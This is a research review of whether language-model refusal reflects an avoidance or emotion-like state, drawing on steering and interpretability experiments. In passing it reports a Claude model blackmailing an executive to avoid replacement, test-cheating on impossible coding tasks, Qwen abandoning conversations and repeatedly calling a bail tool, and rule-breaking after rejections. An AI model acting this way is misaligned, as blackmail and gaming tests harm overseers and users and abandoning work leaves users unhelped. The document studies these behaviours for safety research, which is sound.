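The test of priority is whether an avoidance state can stop other activity. The closest evidence is that Qwen sometimes left WildChat conversations while the user still wanted help. In one case, after Qwen had made a mistake, its stated reason for leaving was to stop the user from relying on incorrect information. That reason might not be accurate, but the interruption had little to do with refusing a harmful request. The researchers also hadn't changed the refusal direction.

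Qwen2.5-7B also sometimes called the bail tool again after the first call had no effect. After 5 to 15 attempts, it stopped and wrote what the user had asked for. The repeated calls might be a determined attempt to escape, but they could also come from language models' tendency to repeat what they have just written, and the model complied in the end.

Reasoning models might also show interruptions, because they could begin working on a request and then stop. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter model on requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Whether the model refused was largely settled at the very start of its written reasoning, often after one sentence. When the researchers gave the model different opening sentences for the same request, some consistently led to refusal and others to compliance.

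The harm in these requests was visible from the beginning, so the model could not have found a new reason to stop later. The result still suggests that this model usually commits to refusing early, rather than becoming more reluctant until it abandons the task. Other models may differ, since refusal in Sarvam-30B seemed to develop as the model wrote, and inserted arguments could reverse GPT-OSS's decisions. The earlier document-sorting example would be a more direct test, because the model finds the harm only partway through.

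### Carrying over into later turns

If refusing puts a model into a lasting state of avoidance, the model should be more guarded in the next turn, even on another subject. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August 2026. Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, is turned down and then asks for less.

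The smaller request asked which institution of a certain kind best fitted a negative description, in the model's opinion. The larger one asked for a ranking of all such institutions, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. This table gives the percentage of smaller requests that four of the models answered:

| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After the larger request |
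| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The models nearly always refused the larger request, and three of the four were then less likely to answer the smaller one than when asked it directly. Answering a harmless question first reduced compliance even more, and did so in all nine models. An earlier turn can therefore make a model less compliant without any refusal, so the drop after the larger request isn't necessarily a sign of lingering caution.

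The fairest test of a general avoidance state measured compliance after a refusal on an unrelated topic. The refusal significantly lowered compliance in five models but raised it in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. Jordan suggests that the Opus models may find a modest request more reasonable after an extreme one. A state that makes a model avoid requests in general should not raise compliance. But the experiment didn't include a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so the drop in the other five models could come from the change of subject.

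These results are also weak evidence about avoiding harm, because the models mostly refused the smaller request on the grounds that they had no good basis for a judgement. Jordan therefore ran a second test on refusals from public safety datasets, most of which involved requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. An earlier refusal didn't significantly increase compliance in any model, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often after one. But the second request was a smaller version of the one the model had just refused, so the model may have refused both for the same reason.

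What the user asked for affected refusals far more than any carry-over did. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material as requests to explain the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every attempt. This result meets the appraisal test because the refusals depended on what an answer would provide, not just on an alarming subject.

Jordan also cites a study by Singhania and colleagues in which attempts to get harmful content succeeded 54.7% of the time overall, but only 6.6% of the time when the model had refused at the start. Refusing may make a model more resistant, but models are also more likely to refuse the most obviously harmful requests at the start, and those attempts would probably have failed later anyway.

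*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found a stronger after-effect, but it came from the user rejecting the model's answers, not from the model refusing. In one scenario, Gemma 3 27B tried to solve impossible puzzles, and the user told it each time that it was still wrong. The researchers ended every conversation with the same neutral message so they could compare the model's reply with its reply after an ordinary conversation. The model sounded more frustrated, and after seven rejections it was substantially more likely to break rules.

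This after-effect, breaking rules, is closer to the opposite of the guardedness we would expect from an avoidance state. The rejections also remained in the conversation, so the model could have been responding to them again.

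## Whether refusal is tied to emotion-like states

If refusal were part of an avoidance state like fear, making a model more fearful should make it refuse more. Language models have directions for emotions as well as for refusal, so researchers can test something close to this. But the emotion directions come from emotional writing, so they might represent only the idea of an emotion rather than a state the model is in.

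### Refusal and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, which runs from calm to highly activated. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for both scales in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models.

The researchers started with 211,225 texts labelled by emotion. To find a direction for each of 27 emotions, they averaged the model's activations on texts with that label and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word from −1 to +1. Llama rated fear −0.70 for valence and +0.80 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

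To find the valence axis, they reduced the 27 directions to the few dimensions along which these differ most. They then chose the weights β that minimise

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

where Z holds each emotion's position on those dimensions and y holds its valence rating. The first term measures how badly the weighted positions predict the ratings, and the second keeps the weights small so that they don't fit noise. The researchers found the arousal axis the same way and set the two axes at right angles.

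The valence and arousal axes were based on ratings of only 27 words, so they were also compared with human ratings of 44,728 words. The valence axis matched these fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the arousal axis matched them poorly (0.23). Steering gave the arousal axis better support, because raising arousal made replies to neutral prompts read as more intense without making them more pleasant or unpleasant.

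Steering along the arousal axis also changed how often the models refused. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, and how many replies degraded into text unlike the model's normal output.

| Model | Arousal lowered most | No steering | Arousal raised most | Degraded replies at the strongest settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 94 | 86.5 | about 5 | 29–71% |
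| Qwen3-8B | 97.0 | 89.5 | 67.0 | 0.5–17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.5 | 89.5 | 67.0 | 0.5% |

Lowering arousal also made Llama refuse 86% of the requests in each of two harmless sets, up from 20% and 8%. Random directions changed its refusal rates by no more than two or three percentage points.

Llama's drop to a 5% refusal rate is weaker evidence because its replies had broken down, and broken replies don't count as compliance. At weaker settings, where fewer than 2% of replies had degraded, reported refusal rates for harmful requests ranged only from 82.5% to 91.5%. Qwen3-14B provides better evidence because its refusals changed while its replies stayed coherent.

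Steering valence affected refusals less consistently. On one set of harmless prompts, steering Llama towards unpleasantness raised refusals from 8% to 55% and steering it towards pleasantness lowered them to 2%, but the pattern was less clear on the other sets. Sun and colleagues infer that valence and arousal play different roles in refusal, but they don't establish why. Part of the reason may be that strong steering towards unpleasantness spoiled 84–94% of replies. Pleasantness may also have mixed effects on wording. Partway through the network, steering towards it made both "nice" and "unfortunately" more likely, and "unfortunately" often begins a polite refusal.

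These results don't look much like fear. Llama rated fear as high in arousal, so a fear-like refusal should become more common as arousal rises. Instead, refusal became less common. Higher arousal also made Llama agree more often with users' political opinions (84%, up from 78%), and lower arousal made it agree less often (61%). So higher arousal seems to make the model go along with users more in general.

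Steering with single emotions doesn't suggest that refusal is tied to fear either. At one setting, the fear direction raised Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 92.5%, but joy raised them to 95.5% and sadness to 98.5%. Excitement also raised them, although Llama rated it as pleasant and high in arousal. Each direction was computed relative to neutral text, so they may all include a general component for emotional writing that makes refusal more likely.

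### Affect or wording?

Sun and colleagues explain their results by what they call *lexical mediation*. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards the unpleasant and calm ends of the axes. Words that open helpful replies, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie further towards the pleasant end. Steering therefore makes one group more likely than the other, and the model continues from whatever it has written.

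When the researchers steered Llama toward higher arousal, the probability that its reply would begin with a refusing word fell from 89.6% to 65.4%, and refusals fell from 86.5% to 59.5%. But both would also fall if steering first changed the decision to refuse, and that decision then changed the words. To test the words' effect directly, the researchers fixed the model's scores for 21 typical words at the values they had when the reply began. Refusals fell to 26.0%, while fixing the scores for 21 random words had no effect.

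This shows that the model needs these words to refuse. It is weaker evidence that steering works through them, because a model that can't produce "can't" at the right moment may fail to write a recognisable refusal even if its internal state favours refusing. Steering towards calm also raised refusals from 26.0% to 44.0% with the words fixed, compared with a rise of only 3.5 points when the words were free to vary. Some of that effect may already have been in the fixed scores, so the result doesn't refute the explanation.

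Another difficulty is that the two groups of words differ by 0.023 in average valence but only about 0.007 in average arousal, so one would expect valence to be the better control. The paper also gives an angle between the groups that points mainly along the arousal axis, which doesn't match these averages. The researchers suggest that steering may also affect planning or attention, and they don't claim that wording is the whole explanation.

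Still, an association between emotional tone and certain words explains most of these results without any emotional state. When the researchers computed the refusal direction by the 2024 method, it lay at 86.5° to the plane containing the two axes, almost a right angle. Adding the refusal direction therefore adds almost no unpleasantness or arousal directly, though refusal and affect might still interact in later layers, as other directions at right angles do.

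### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text.

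The resulting directions responded to meaning and not just to emotional words, as an appraisal of circumstances should. In one message, a user felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wanted more. Activity along the "terrified" direction was higher when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although only one digit changed.

The researchers also tested whether the directions affected the model's preferences. They had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.74).

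Steering along "hostile" while the model read an activity lowered that activity's Elo score by an average of 303 points, and steering along "blissful" raised it by 212. On the usual Elo scale, a 303-point drop reduces an even chance of being chosen to about 15%. The model answered with a single letter, so the effect can't come from words that express refusal. But steering may have changed what the activity seemed to involve, much as adding the word "hostile" to its description would.

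Harmful requests sometimes activated the "angry" direction. In one case, a user asked for features that would keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. The direction was active while the model reasoned about exploiting vulnerable people, less active as it refused, and still less active when it offered other help. The direction was also active on refusals in training transcripts, including a refusal to design features that exploit children's brain development. The researchers found such cases by searching for transcripts where the direction was highly active, so the examples don't show how often anger accompanies refusal or whether refusal depends on it.

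Anger doesn't obviously fit an avoidance state, since Goldenberg and Gross associate it with approach and confrontation. Frijda's concept of a readiness to reject something might include anger. But when a user mentioned an attachment that was missing, the "surprised" direction was active instead. Joad and colleagues found that some open models use partly shared mechanisms to decline harmful requests and requests with missing information. If Claude does the same, the shared part would be hard to identify with any one emotion.

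The "desperate" direction had wider effects. In a simulated company, an earlier version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials without steering, 72% when steered towards desperation and 0% when steered away from it. On programming tasks with impossible tests, steering from one extreme to the other raised cheating from about 5% to 70%. One direction therefore influenced actions as different as blackmail and cheating on tests, which is evidence of fan-out.

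However, Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state. The directions mostly tracked the emotion most relevant to the current passage. On the user's turn they tended to reflect the user's emotion, and just before the model's turn they predicted the emotional content of its reply. Earlier context could still affect them. For example, activity along the "happy" direction was lower over identical sentences about a couple's anniversary party if their marriage had been going badly.

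The researchers also trained a detector to find emotions that a character had but wasn't showing. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of dialogues with a hidden emotion, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion. The researchers suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model might store it with earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed.

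### Attaching valence to a place

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked for stored traces of this kind. Their method resembles the experiment in which mice learned to avoid a chamber where researchers had stimulated them. They computed a valence direction from passages about pleasant states such as relief and serenity and unpleasant ones such as dread and distress. Each session had three steps:

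1. The model visited two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. On each visit it wrote a few sentences about its experience there.
2. During the visits to one zone, chosen at random, the researchers steered the model along the valence direction. They didn't steer it during visits to the other.
3. They switched steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

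More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. But steering also changed what the model wrote. Under negative steering, one model described a zone as terrifying and its silence as crushing, so it could have based its choice on those descriptions.

To rule this out, the researchers used the model's cache, which stores numbers called keys and values for each token the model reads. The model uses these numbers when it processes later tokens. Steering changes them, and the changes remain after steering stops. In a stricter version of the experiment, the model wrote every description without steering. The researchers then had it reread the text, steering it only while it reread the visits to one zone. They compared its choice with the one it made after rereading the same text without steering.

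They measured preference by the margin

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and the hidden effect by

Δm = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with it, so Δm was 1.75. The model chose the steered zone both times, but the odds in favour of that zone rose from about 6 to 1 without steering to about 34 to 1 with it.

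This hidden effect grew with the strength of steering and reversed when the steering was reversed. It was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B. Random directions generally had much smaller effects. In the five models, directions for other contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, also had smaller effects than valence did. When the researchers asked which zone the model would *avoid*, its answers shifted the opposite way, so steering wasn't just making the model more likely to name one zone. In most models, steering barely affected how accurately the model repeated the descriptions.

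The persistence test requires this comparison, although the comparison doesn't show that the effect fades. The trace may be more like a memory that a place was bad than a lasting mood.

Another result supports that interpretation. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them, then steered the model while it read about them. In the three models tested, this affected the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits did (between 0.99 and 1.08 times as much). When both the model and Maya visited the zones, steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence mainly becomes a property of the zone. Similarly, a person might avoid a restaurant because a friend had a bad meal there.

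Both the effect of the text and the hidden effect were almost absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, and grew mostly during preference optimisation, a stage of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Yet the base model's valence direction was almost identical to the finished model's (cosine similarity 0.995). Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to choice. Alternatively, base models may just be bad at saying which of two things they would choose.

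In a final experiment, OLMo-2-32B had tools that could apply or remove the steering. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and weaker negative steering on about 21%, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random steering. It didn't seek out positive steering significantly more often than when the researchers had imposed none. In one conversation, it removed the negative steering and denied having personal experiences in the same turn. The experiment didn't separate the steering's hidden effects from its effects on the visible text, so the model may have been reacting to its own words.

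### Representing fear and being afraid

Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion directions from stories, and the directions respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as Claude's. In a reply to that study, Goldenberg and Gross suggest that such directions may be learned concepts rather than emotional states. A model could use a concept of fear without being afraid, just as a novelist can work out what a terrified character will do next while feeling calm. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets situations flexibly, but they see no sign of the reorganised processing they require for an emotional state.

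Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a representation of fear isn't by itself an emotion of the model's own, because a model can represent fear and attribute it to a user or a character. Zare describes fear as a family of states that direct attention to a threat, change which actions are likely, and tend to lead to vigilance, withdrawal or confrontation. On this view, neither a "fear" direction nor a refusal direction could be an emotion by itself.

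The best way to answer this is to look at how the representation affects behaviour. Steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat on its own programming tasks, whereas a novelist who imagines a desperate character doesn't usually start cheating at her own work. Claude's assistant is arguably also a character, and steering may have made the model write a more desperate one, but the code it wrote still exploited the tests. For a system that acts by writing, there may be little practical difference between portraying its own character as desperate and acting desperately.

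This answer doesn't meet the requirement for reorganised processing, but Berg and Kaiser provide some relevant evidence. A token's keys affect how much later tokens attend to it, and its values determine what information they get from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the hidden effect came from changed keys, so a valenced state had altered what the model later attended to. In Qwen3-14B, most of the effect came from changed values. Neither result amounts to the narrowing of attention found in fear.

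Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body for emotion. In their example, a group under threat narrows its shared attention and makes decisions faster, although no single body contains the group's fear. Zare, however, counts a system as having grounded emotions only if it has internal variables that matter to its own continued operation. For example, a robot has to stop when its battery is empty, but a language model can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is empty. Lasting emotional character would also require a continuous history and a stable sense of self.

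These requirements are reasonable for emotion or character, but an integrated avoidance state needs less. It could exist in a system with nothing of its own at stake. Zare accepts that current models have a limited form of functional emotional organisation.

The refusal direction clearly prepares the model for one kind of reply, but in Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test it had little effect on whether the model represented a request as harmful. An emotion direction raises almost the opposite doubt, because it might represent fear without preparing the model to act on it.

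### Whether the concept only predicts the text

Adding a direction for rain to a model's activations would probably make it mention umbrellas, because umbrellas often appear in text about rain. Zare concedes that emotion directions might work the same way, since human writing contains many connections between emotions and what people do. If so, steering towards desperation makes cheating more likely because desperate people in stories cheat. Lexical mediation is much the same idea applied to individual words.

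Some results count against the simplest form of this objection. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, it could cheat without showing any desperation in its writing, so emotional wording hadn't caused the cheating. The fixed-text experiment is more convincing, because the visible words were identical and steering had stopped before the model chose. The base model is also a problem for the objection, because it had learned only to predict text and had nearly the same valence direction, but that direction hardly affected its choices.

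A subtler form of the objection remains unanswered. The model may have associated a zone with the idea "pleasant" and then predicted that anyone would choose a pleasant place, which would explain the results for Maya and Sam. Zare suggests looking for a structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that concepts learned from human text can't fully explain. The experiment in which OLMo removed negative steering comes closest to finding one, but it would need to be repeated with the visible text held fixed.

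### The same test with a refusal direction

None of the place-preference experiments described here, including Berg and Kaiser's, tested a refusal direction. The fixed-text design would suit such a test. Researchers could add the direction while a model reads about its visits to one zone, then stop adding it and see which zone the model chooses. If the direction carries an avoidance state, the model should tend to choose the other zone. If the direction only selects between refusing and complying, adding it should affect the choice no more than adding a random direction does.

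Researchers would turn steering off before the model answered, which avoids the indiscriminate refusals that spoil many other tests. Some tendency to decline might still carry over in the cache, so they should ask both which zone the model would continue in and which it would avoid. A general reluctance to answer would affect both questions alike, whereas avoidance of one zone would make the model less likely to name that zone in the first answer and more likely to name it in the second.

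Researchers should also run the test with the harmfulness direction. A model that associates one zone with harm might choose the other without being in any avoidance state, and the refusal direction could have the same effect if it partly represents harm. Rewriting the visits as Maya's would also help. If steering during her visits changed the model's choice just as much, it would probably have marked the zone as bad for anyone. If steering changed the choice only when the visits were the model's own, that would be better evidence of a state belonging to the model.
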